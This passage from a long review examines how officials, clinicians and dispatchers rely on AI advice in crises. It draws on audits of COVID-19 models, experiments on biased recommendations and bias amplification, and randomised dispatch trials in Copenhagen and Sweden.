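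SAPEA describes one such weakness. Developers sometimes took scans of infected patients from one place and scans of uninfected patients from another. A model trained on these scans can learn to tell the two places apart instead of detecting infection, for instance by the look of each scanner's images, and it will still score well if the test scans come from the same two sources. It fails only when a hospital uses it on its own patients, whose scans all come from the same machine. The data also came disproportionately from wealthier patients, so models performed poorly for underrepresented groups.

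These audits cover models from the first months of the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of how well medical AI works today. A more recent study ran into a different obstacle, missing patient data. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* aimed to test COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries, starting with 144 models that were suitable in principle. The researchers excluded 35 for a high risk of bias and another 94 because the patient data lacked information the models required, such as scans or blood values, or had it for fewer than one patient in five. Eleven more models lacked a complete description, which left four to test.

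The researchers could not test 86% of the 109 models that passed the check for bias, because the dataset lacked some of the inputs. The hospitals may still have been able to take some of these measurements. A model that fills the gaps with typical values and displays a risk score as usual is more dangerous for a clinician than one that can't run, because its failure is harder to notice.

### Where AI copes with a crisis and where it does not

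SAPEA concludes that AI works best on well-defined tasks with plenty of data, in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It can monitor the environment, support early warnings, assess damage from satellite images and sort through social media posts. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, responders used it to filter and locate unverified reports. AI is less suited to new situations without training data, to places where local knowledge matters, and to judging whether a source is reliable. SAPEA also advises against leaving moral trade-offs to AI.

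These are broad judgments about kinds of tasks. The working group wrote the review in under six months and chose not to assess individual products. The review's evidence on language models includes systems as old as GPT-4, so that part is probably the most outdated. The warnings about missing data should stay valid longer, since even a much more capable model cannot count cases that were never recorded.

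Some tasks suit AI in some respects but not others. SAPEA lists damage assessment from satellite images among AI's strengths, but also cites evidence that these models perform worse when people use them in a different region or for a different type of disaster. AI can also map buildings that are missing from official records, but tools produced very different building maps of Cairo, Lagos and Kinshasa. A relief planner who sees only one of those maps has no reason to suspect that another tool would have drawn the city differently, whereas an empty area would at least have prompted the planner to ask about it.

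Errors are even harder to catch when there is no true answer to compare the advice with. Researchers ranked communes in Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, using two methods on the same datasets. Many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were among the least vulnerable by the other. A wrong ranking might direct aid for years without anyone finding out, whereas a wrong flood forecast becomes obvious within days.

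Hurricane forecasting, by contrast, has good data to work with. Hurricanes recur every year, satellites can track a storm despite damage on the ground, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. According to SAPEA, AI models have outperformed the best conventional, physics-based models at weather forecasting, including predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. They also run much faster, so forecasters can issue warnings earlier and update them more often. Relying more on AI in a hurricane emergency therefore gives people better information.

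That advantage applies to the storm itself. To predict which hospitals will flood or which roads people can use to escape, a model still needs current data from the ground. SAPEA reports progress in forecasting very rare cyclones, but says that AI is generally less reliable in unprecedented extremes, where physics-based models often extrapolate better. It therefore recommends combining the two kinds of model, since models with different weaknesses are less likely to fail together.

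People who receive advice can also misjudge unprecedented events. In July 2021, European weather services correctly predicted the extent and scale of the floods in north-western Europe. Although these forecasts did not come from an AI adviser, officials had to decide whether to act on them, as they would with an AI's advice. According to Lee and colleagues, regional and local decision-makers in Germany dismissed the warnings because they could not imagine so much rain falling in so short a time. They ordered evacuations late, and dozens of people were killed or injured.

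## Biased advice and the decisions of public officials

The flood warnings that German officials dismissed in July 2021 were correct. Officials can also do harm by following advice that researchers call biased, meaning that it is wrong mainly about certain people. For example, software might overstate how dangerous Black men are. An official who follows such advice treats people unequally, even if the official is not prejudiced.

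### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. For the same emergency, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

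One group decided without advice. The other four received advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers biased one version by training it on just 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. A second version treated all groups alike. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). GPT-2's age matters little here, because participants saw only a line of advice that any model could have produced.

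The table gives the odds of calling the police for an African-American man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

| | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
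| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical expertise did not clearly protect against this effect.

The participants may have had some bias to begin with. Without advice, the data are compatible with odds up to 17% higher for African-American men among clinicians and up to 50% higher among non-experts. Adam and colleagues also point out that stating a man's race or religion may not trigger prejudice the way a name, an accent or a photograph would.

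### Why the flag did less harm

The flag worked mainly by weakening the advice. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no significant effect (0.87). That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The resulting difference in how participants treated the two races is less certain. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the flag clearly reduced the disparity for Muslim men, but among clinicians the reduction for African-American men, from 1.54 to 1.12, could be due to chance.

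Unbiased advice also had less influence when it was phrased as a flag. An unbiased recommendation to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so by a factor of 2.74, compared with 1.57 for a flag. The unbiased flag had no significant effect on non-experts. Replacing recommendations with flags may therefore reduce over-reliance on a biased model but increase under-reliance on a sound one, and an authority has to choose the wording before it knows which kind of model it has.

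Clinicians followed the unbiased flag to some extent and ignored the biased one, which would be ideal if they could tell the two apart. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many men that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might have followed a model that was biased against one group but flagged a normal number of people overall.

The two formats also differed in content as well as wording. When the model detected no risk of violence, one format recommended medical help and the other showed no flag. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of softer language from the effect of showing nothing in those cases.

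A policy change in Kentucky provides evidence from real decisions about bail, the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. Judges already had a computed risk score for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to demand money from anyone whose score was low or moderate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases just below the cut-off for high risk with cases just above it, before and after the change. The recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in these borderline cases, although the score was still calculated the same way.

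Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, because some of the blame falls on whoever designed it if a released defendant commits another crime. This differs from the usual account of automation bias, since a judge who follows advice for protection may have read the evidence carefully. Better displays or more training would do little to change this behavior. Similarly, students in Skitka's cockpit experiment who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors.

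Immigration detention may work in a similar way. Albright describes research by Hausman showing that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its software stopped recommending release. The agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing recommendation.

### Keeping a bias after the machine is gone

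In these examples, the harm would stop once the authority fixed the software or switched it off. Bias amplification requires a more lasting change, in which the official absorbs the software's bias or the software is trained on the official's biased decisions.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people absorb an AI's bias. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from simulated tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave a diagnosis for each sample. It was always wrong on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which people working alone found easy, and always right on the others.

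In the second of three experiments, 199 people classified 60 samples, half of the people with the AI and half without. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without it. In the third experiment, 197 people did one round with the AI and one without, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong.

| | First round | Second round |
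|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, no AI in either round | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they no longer had its help. They also extended the mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, they classified an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet used the AI.

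Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since 81% of participants in the third experiment had noticed them. Doing the task alone first did not help people resist the bad advice either, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. These participants' error rate rose from 7% to 37% as soon as the AI was introduced.

It is less clear what the participants had learned. They never found out whether their answers were right, so some may have concluded that the AI knew something about those samples that the instructions had left out. Vicente and Matute also consider the possibility that people had lost the habit of examining the samples and needed time to regain it. That would explain why errors fell by about half in the second experiment, though they barely fell in the third. The second round immediately followed the first, so the experiments cannot show whether a bias would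 last until the next day. They also dealt only with the colour of cells, and did not test whether a dispatcher might absorb a prejudice about a neighbourhood in the same way.

Warnings reduce the effect but don't remove it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But participants who had read a general warning about errors and bias still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

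### When the machine learns from people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which a bias passed from people to a machine and back to other people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

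A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network's advice. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. When the two answers differed, people switched 33% of the time. The share of their first answers that were "more sad", given before they saw any advice on that group of faces, also rose from half at the start to 61% in the last block of trials.

The bias did not grow when people replaced the network in the chain. After seeing other people's answers, participants answered "more sad" 55% of the time, about as often as the first group, and the people they then advised did not drift. Participants switched their answers in only 11% of disagreements when they knew that the adviser was a person, but in 32% when the researchers falsely labelled the human answers as an AI's. The AI label therefore accounts for most of the switching, and it also contributed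 to the drift.

Why did the network exaggerate a bias of three percentage points? The answer lies in the disorder of the data. The first participants often disagreed with the true average, so their answers gave the network a poor guide to the faces. Take the extreme case, in which answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A model that answers "sad" 53% of the time matches the data in

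$$0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 0.50$$

of cases, while one that always answers "sad" matches it in 0.53. A model that aims for the highest accuracy will therefore always answer "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on such random answers, and it called every group of faces sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same three-point bias, the bias stayed at three points.

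This matters for emergencies because hurried records are noisy. Suppose that call-takers in a disaster mark calls as "violent" almost at random, but do so for 53% of calls from one district and 47% from another. A model that outputs the likelier label would mark every call from the first district as violent and none from the second, turning a six-point gap into a 100-point gap. If it displayed the probability instead, the gap would stay at six points. The example doesn't show whether emergency services' records are ever this noisy or their software ever this crude.

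Glickman and Sharot followed the bias through one round. They did not train a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced, so their "snowball effect" is a prediction about further rounds. Influence can also be beneficial. In another of their experiments, people estimated the share of dots moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in their own first estimates. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

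Predictive policing could create such a loop because the software learns from recorded crime, and police record more crime where they patrol. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri studied an American-style system in which software selects small areas, called patrol boxes, that officers must visit on every shift. The extra patrols reduced serious property and violent crime, but they also had disproportionate racial effects on arrests, including arrests after traffic incidents, where officers have discretion. If the software then learns from those arrests, it could send still more patrols to the same places.

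An officer who understood how the data were produced could correct for this. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 captains of Colombia's national police, who routinely use reported crime to decide where to send patrols. Their preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, indicates that officers tended to take the figures at face value and not allow for crimes missing from the records. Someone who assumes that an area with no cases marked on an Ebola map has no Ebola makes the same mistake.

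### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

Even unbiased software can lead to discrimination if officials follow its advice more readily for some people than for others. Researchers call this selective adherence, and three experiments in the Netherlands tested for it. Participants received a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly or well, and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

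In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. The second found the same, but participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this selective adherence.

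The researchers ran that last experiment shortly after a national scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants tested before the scandal. Civil servants might always have behaved differently from the general public, or the earlier result might have been a fluke. Selective adherence among public officials is therefore possible but not established.

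Real bail decisions give some support to the idea of selective adherence. In slides on the Kentucky policy, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out, and those facts could differ between the groups on average. Even so, the result shows how a recommendation that treats two defendants alike can end in unequal bail.

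In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?* (Lee, 2025), American police officers read profiles of young offenders and estimated each one's chance of being rearrested within three years, before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. When the profiles disclosed race, officers initially gave Black offenders higher estimates than white offenders with the same characteristics, then lowered those estimates after seeing the prediction. In this case the software countered a human bias, but only Black officers lowered their estimates significantly. White officers hardly changed theirs, so the correction may have been smallest among some of those who needed it.

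Unlike the officers, the clinicians in the crisis-line experiment showed no clear bias until the software introduced one. Whether advice makes decisions more or less fair depends on whether the person or the software is more biased to begin with.

### Screeners who overruled wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can resist bad advice comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls to help them decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If the software scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. For some time, a fault made the software read parts of families' records as zero and display scores that were too low or too high.

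In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than displayed, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 57% of the calls that the software wrongly placed in the group requiring a supervisor's approval to close, compared with 66% of the whole group.

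They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, so in automation bias terms they avoided omission errors more reliably than commission errors. An inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated, except at the very top of the scale. The overall result is therefore less reassuring for families that the software wrongly rates as dangerous.

The screeners took some account of the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have scored 18 or higher for removal, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of investigations that ended without any services for the family fell from 63% to 56%. The gap in investigations between Black and white children narrowed because screeners investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children.

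"True score" here means the score the software should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction. Screeners who relied on the caller's account and the family's file would tend to agree with the true score, because the software drew on much of the same file. The results show that screeners kept using other evidence, which automation bias is supposed to prevent, but they do not prove that anyone spotted an error in a score.

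De-Arteaga and colleagues credit three conditions with helping screeners resist erroneous scores. Screeners could see the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, they had time to inspect those records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not test whether any of these conditions mattered, because all three applied to every screener. The third seems to conflict with Vicente and Matute's experiment, in which people who first worked alone still followed the AI's errors. But those people had practiced on only 40 samples, which is far less experience than screeners gain from years of taking calls about children.

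This kind of fault was probably easier to catch than bias, because a screener could see that a low score didn't fit a file listing several earlier investigations. If a model rates every Black man as slightly more dangerous, any one of its recommendations could still be reasonable. Someone would have to compare many cases to see the pattern, which is a job for an auditor rather than a person answering a call.

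### Whether pressure makes discrimination worse

None of the experiments on biased advice described here compared hurried with unhurried people, or stressed with calm ones, so the common assumption that hurried officials discriminate more when they have biased software is still an inference. Adam and colleagues studied decisions about emergencies, but participants answered an online survey without a deadline. The researchers also excluded everyone who finished in under five minutes, which was a sensible way to remove careless answers but also removed the people who had decided fastest.

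Some of the other evidence concerns quick decisions. Kentucky judges set bail within minutes, and participants in Glickman and Sharot's first experiment saw the faces for only half a second. They cite earlier research in which people read ambiguous expressions more negatively after a brief look, so haste may have contributed to the original bias. But every participant saw the faces for the same length of time, so the experiment did not test the effect of haste, and a tendency to see sadness in faces is very different from discrimination against a group.

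Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer come closest to stating the full claim in *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias*. They describe police officers who make demanding decisions under pressure, often knowing little about the person in front of them, and propose a cycle in which AI tools supply biased information that shapes those decisions. They offer this as a framework and did not test whether pressure speeds up the cycle.

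A simple model shows what would have to be true. Let *w* be the share of cases in which an official adopts the software's advice, and suppose that it is the same for everyone. In the remaining cases the official decides alone. The gap between two groups, for instance in how often they face the police, is then

$$\text{gap} = w \times \text{advice gap} + (1 - w) \times \text{official's own gap}$$

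Suppose the software recommends the police for 60% of Black men and 30% of white men in similar emergencies, while the official alone would treat them equally. If *w* rose from 0.41 to 0.59, as acceptance of flawed advice did under the timer in the alien experiment, the gap would grow from about 12 percentage points to 18.

If the official's own gap is 20 points and the software's is 5, the same rise in *w* would reduce the gap in final decisions from about 14 points to 11. Greater reliance makes discrimination worse only when the software is more biased than the person using it. In the luggage experiment with a five-second limit, hurried people did not rely on the aid more. If officials responded the same way, time pressure would not change the gap through greater reliance.

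The model leaves out two things that pressure might change. An official with less time may fall back on stereotypes, which would increase their own gap, or may follow harsh advice more readily for one group than for another. The model also treats *w* as a general response to advice, whereas the Allegheny screeners resisted particular scores by consulting the file. A deadline that left no time to do so would remove that protection even if their attitude to the software stayed the same. This is the strongest reason to expect harm, because it requires no assumption about prejudice or fear. It is still an inference from one county's experience, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not compare the screeners' speed.

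Researchers could test the claim directly by repeating the crisis-line experiment with a deadline for half of the participants, but they would need a much larger sample. Suppose a deadline raised the odds ratio for African-American men from 1.54 to 2.1. Based on the precision Adam and colleagues achieved with 90 clinicians in the relevant group, an experiment would need roughly 540 clinicians with a deadline and 540 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Together, that is more than twice the number of clinicians they recruited for all five of their groups.

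## Trials and observation in emergency services

Two randomised trials have tested how emergency dispatchers, who work under real pressure, respond to advice from AI. In Copenhagen, alerts about possible cardiac arrests hardly changed what dispatchers did. In Sweden, dispatchers followed the software's suggestion about four times in five.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen software analyzed calls in both groups, but dispatchers saw its alerts in only one. Blomberg and colleagues compared the groups using calls in which a national register later confirmed a cardiac arrest. They excluded some of these, such as calls from people who had already begun chest compressions.

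| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but recognition had little room to improve. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, the margin by which the software had outperformed dispatchers on earlier calls. However, every call in the trial had triggered an alert, and arrests that the software can recognise seem to be easier for people too. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, so even recognising every arrest would have added only 9.5 points. The data are compatible with a gain of almost 7 points, equal to most of the arrests that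 dispatchers missed without help.

The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts had little influence. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared for those who did not see one. In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest despite the alert on the screen.

Those 22 calls are cases of under-reliance. The trial provides much less evidence on the two errors typical of automation bias. Its main comparison left out false alerts, so it does not show whether alerts led dispatchers to send more teams to patients who didn't need them. It also left out calls without an alert, in which a dispatcher who had come to depend on the software might have been less vigilant. The software missed about 15% of all cardiac arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch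 Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a later study of the arrests that such software misses. Often the caller had described the symptoms misleadingly, had said that the patient was breathing normally, or had trouble with the language. The same things can mislead a dispatcher, so the software may give no alert in some of the calls where a second opinion would help most.

### Whether dispatchers were wrong to hold back

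Blomberg and colleagues regard the dispatchers' failure to follow the alerts as the main problem, and say in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more training. Their figures also allow a more favourable view of the dispatchers. If dispatchers in both groups had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs to people who were not in cardiac arrest, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have increased emergency runs by 2.7%.

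If missing an arrest is 20 times as harmful as sending a team for nothing, as assumed earlier, a dispatcher should act on any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being right. About 18% of all the alerts were right, but most of the correct ones concerned arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Among the alerts that would have changed what dispatchers did, only 54 in 1,573 (3.4%) were right. Dispatchers were therefore right to hold back under this assumption, though not if a missed arrest is 40 times as harmful.

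This rough calculation leaves out the seconds dispatchers would have saved in the arrests they did recognise, and the fact that a dispatcher can send an ambulance urgently without recognising an arrest. But it still shows that an alarm's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether people should obey it. They need to know how often the alarm is right when they see nothing wrong, and that figure is usually lower.

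In Copenhagen, the software showed only about five alerts a day, of which about one was real, across an entire dispatch centre that received more than 450 calls a day. An individual dispatcher would have seen an alert only occasionally and had few chances to learn when to believe it. Fatigue from constant false alarms, a common explanation for ignored alarms, is therefore probably not the whole explanation there.

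The instructions also included no step between ignoring an alert and sending the full team. Asking the caller again about the patient's breathing would have been an easy way to check, though nothing stopped dispatchers from doing so on their own.

### Choosing the next patient in Sweden

Ambulance services often have more patients waiting than vehicles to send. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software for this situation in two Swedish regions. When an ambulance became free and at least two lower-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher could select those patients and press a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had assessed the patients, then sent the ambulance to one of the patients.

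The trial covered 1,245 of these choices between February 2021 and December 2024. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient in the worst condition, judged by vital signs such as pulse and temperature that the crews measured later.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher chose the model's patient | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Choice was correct | 62.5% | 68.3% |
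| Median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

For comparison, picking patients at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, because ties counted as correct.

Dispatchers agreed with the model in more than half of cases without seeing its advice, so the 80.9% agreement rate overstates how much they relied on it. If the advice never made them reject a patient they would otherwise have chosen, it changed their minds in about 58% of the cases where they would have disagreed with the model. That is close to the rate at which laboratory participants switched to a machine's answer in the simulated drone strikes. Professionals with real patients were apparently no more resistant to advice than volunteers, although they had better software and good reason to listen to it.

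Dispatchers were correct in 68.3% of cases, but would have been correct in 72.2% if they had always followed the model. The difference comes entirely from the 19% of cases in which they overruled it, where the model's choice would have been correct more often than theirs by about 20 percentage points. Some of these "mistakes" may have been good decisions, because a dispatcher may have heard something on the phone that vital signs don't capture.

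The overall benefit is uncertain. The 5.8-point gain was only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that it could become non-significant if they repeated the random procedure for filling in missing vital signs. In their dispatch review, Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. The change in what dispatchers did is much larger and clearer than the benefit to patients.

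The software also displayed its confidence, with a red mark for high and an orange one for low. Following the mark would have been correct 78.5% of the time when it was red and 67.4% when it was orange, but dispatchers followed both at almost the same rate, 81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange. This did little harm, because they were no better than the model at the low-confidence cases. Where people are better than the model at those cases, ignoring the colour would lead to more mistakes.

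Dispatchers took about half as long to send the ambulance when they had the software's advice. This may be purely a benefit, since patients get help sooner. But dispatchers may also have spent less time discussing the case with the nurses, which was the main check on the software. The recorded times are not enough to tell whether they did.

### Four years of use

Most laboratory experiments end within hours, but the Swedish trial lasted long enough for habits to form. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the odds of dispatchers following the model fell by 2% a month, though the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Over 46 months, a decline of that size would cut the odds by more than half, for example by taking the rate from 88% to 74%. Reliance may therefore have weakened with experience, whereas growing complacency would have increased it.

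The accuracy of choices made without advice did not change over the same period, so dispatchers do not seem to have learned from the model or lost skill by using it.

There are signs that dispatchers wanted the software's help. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had started another comparison of the same patients before sending an ambulance. The software had hidden its advice in 200 of the 350, whereas an even split would have been 175. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers tried again in the hope of seeing the advice.

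### Why the two trials differ

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| How the advice appeared | Unrequested, during a call | After the dispatcher pressed a button |
| What following it required | Sending an ambulance and a physician's vehicle | Choosing who got an ambulance that was leaving anyway |
| How often it was right | About 18% of alerts | About 72% of choices |
| Further information | None | Available with a click |
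| Urgency | A possible cardiac arrest, with the caller on the line | Lower-priority patients, with a median wait of 45 minutes before an ambulance set out |

Dispatchers relied less on AI in the more urgent situation. This doesn't show that urgency reduces reliance, because the other four differences also favour the Swedish system. The harm done by following wrong advice may have mattered most. Following a false alert in Copenhagen took two vehicles away from other emergencies. In Sweden, a dispatcher who followed a bad suggestion sent the ambulance to the wrong patient, but would have had to leave someone waiting anyway.

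Neither trial compared busy with quiet moments or reported how stressed the dispatchers were. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, a study of Copenhagen call recordings from nearly the same period, examined whether a caller's emotional state affected the help that dispatchers gave. A caller's panic is audible in a recording, but a dispatcher's calm professional voice may conceal how much they are struggling.

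Unusually, both trials established afterwards whether the advice had been right. Lee and colleagues searched for research on AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies, of which these two were the only randomised trials. Eleven of the others developed models and tested them on old records, so no dispatcher could follow or ignore the advice. In one evaluation, software already in use recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The software in Copenhagen was faster than dispatchers by about the same margin, but it did not make them any faster.

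### Hospital staff under sustained load

Evidence from hospitals is also mixed. Blomberg and colleagues cite a review of decision support in emergency departments, which found that clinicians considered such tools useful but rarely used them. They also cite a trial that found no evidence that software for interpreting babies' heart rates during labour prevented poor outcomes. Staff may have ignored the software, or its warnings may have been unhelpful or come too late to act on.

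The COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, seems to have increased reliance on AI. In research cited by SAPEA, British health workers said extra work and a backlog of patients had forced them to give up their scepticism and accept support from AI. Staff shortages also brought in clinicians with little relevant experience, who may be less able to challenge a wrong suggestion. SAPEA lists fatigue and inexperience among the possible causes of uncritical acceptance.

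Yet SAPEA also warns that in a crisis people tend to discard technology they are uncomfortable with. Both observations may be right if the length of the crisis matters. A pandemic lasts long enough for an overworked department to introduce a tool and get used to it, whereas someone facing a sudden disaster falls back on what they already know. The health workers were also describing their willingness to use AI at all, and accepting a tool because there are too few staff doesn't show that people stop checking its individual recommendations.

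### What ambulance crews expect

For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about stress, trust and the moments when they could use advice. The interviews took place in June and July 2025 and lasted 22 to 63 minutes. Nine of the clinicians were paramedics, with an average of 14 years' experience. The rest were emergency medical technicians, who have less training, and most of them had worked for only a few years. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and personal referrals, so the group may not be typical.

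One interviewee described getting "tunnel vision" on stressful calls and missing information that would have come out in a calmer setting. Hou and colleagues compare this with an earlier simulation of a cardiac emergency, in which paramedics under high stress still completed the steps of a well-rehearsed checklist but communicated less well and remembered less about the case.

Stress could make AI advice worse even if it doesn't change how much people rely on it. The software depends on what the crew enters or says aloud, and a stressed paramedic may leave out a symptom or describe it misleadingly. The same paramedic would then have to judge the advice, unaware of what was missing. Ten of the 25 interviewees worried that wrong or missing entries would lead to errors later.

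| Concern about AI | Interviewees who raised it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented answers | 19 |
| More mental load or distraction | 15 |
| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
| Over-reliance and loss of skill | 9 |
| Legal liability | 9 |
| Lost connections and other technical failures | 7 |

Those who mentioned over-reliance were especially concerned about less experienced colleagues. They were predicting how other people would behave, which is weaker evidence than observing that behavior.

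A laboratory can hardly reproduce workers' concern about liability. One paramedic said that if the AI recommended the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable". Someone who expects to be blamed for an AI's mistakes has a reason to ignore its advice, however accurate it is on average. Judges in Kentucky seem to have faced the opposite incentive, since an official recommendation protected them from blame and they followed it more. Whether AI advice protects workers from blame or exposes them to it may therefore affect reliance as much as stress does.

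A single failure could also make people stop using a tool. One technician said that if the tool lost its connection in the field, nobody would ever take it out again. That would be an overreaction if the fault were rare, but it would be sensible in a rural area with poor coverage, where the fault would keep happening.

When the researchers asked how AI could help, interviewees suggested using it almost entirely for work with the patient, during assessment, treatment and the drive to hospital. They wanted help calculating doses, interpreting heart traces and remembering rarely used protocols. They seldom suggested AI for the arrival at the scene or the first contact with the patient. Many of their ideas could work through sound, which would leave the user's eyes and hands free. AI could also help during the drive to the scene, which one paramedic already uses to look up protocols.

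The paper bases its design recommendations partly on the claim that clinicians rarely wanted AI during assessment and treatment, when mental load is highest, but its own list of their suggestions shows the opposite. The researchers had also asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was always right, so the list shows where they would welcome perfect advice. Crews might not want advice at the same moments if they had to check it.

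Few interviewees had used AI on a call. Most who had used AI did so for training or study, so the interviews provide little evidence of how crews respond to advice from a real system. The interviews are most useful for explaining why someone might reject that advice.

### First plans after the Nepal earthquake

The clearest report of responders using AI because they were short of time comes from the April 2015 earthquake in Nepal. According to SAPEA, staff of the disaster charity Rescue Global had AI systems draft their initial plans when under heavy time pressure. They then refined the plans and used the software to check whether the underlying assumptions still held. This left them more time to compare alternatives.

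In the laboratory, a timer increased over-reliance most when people saw the advice before forming a view, and starting from a machine's draft puts people in a similar position. The responders may have avoided over-reliance by continuing to test the plan after they adopted it. A first plan that people intend to revise is also less risky than a final recommendation.

SAPEA does not say how many plans the responders made this way, how often they changed them, or how good the plans were. It says that the deployment helped save a number of lives but does not compare this with what would have happened without the system. Nick Jennings, a member of SAPEA's working group, helped develop the system.

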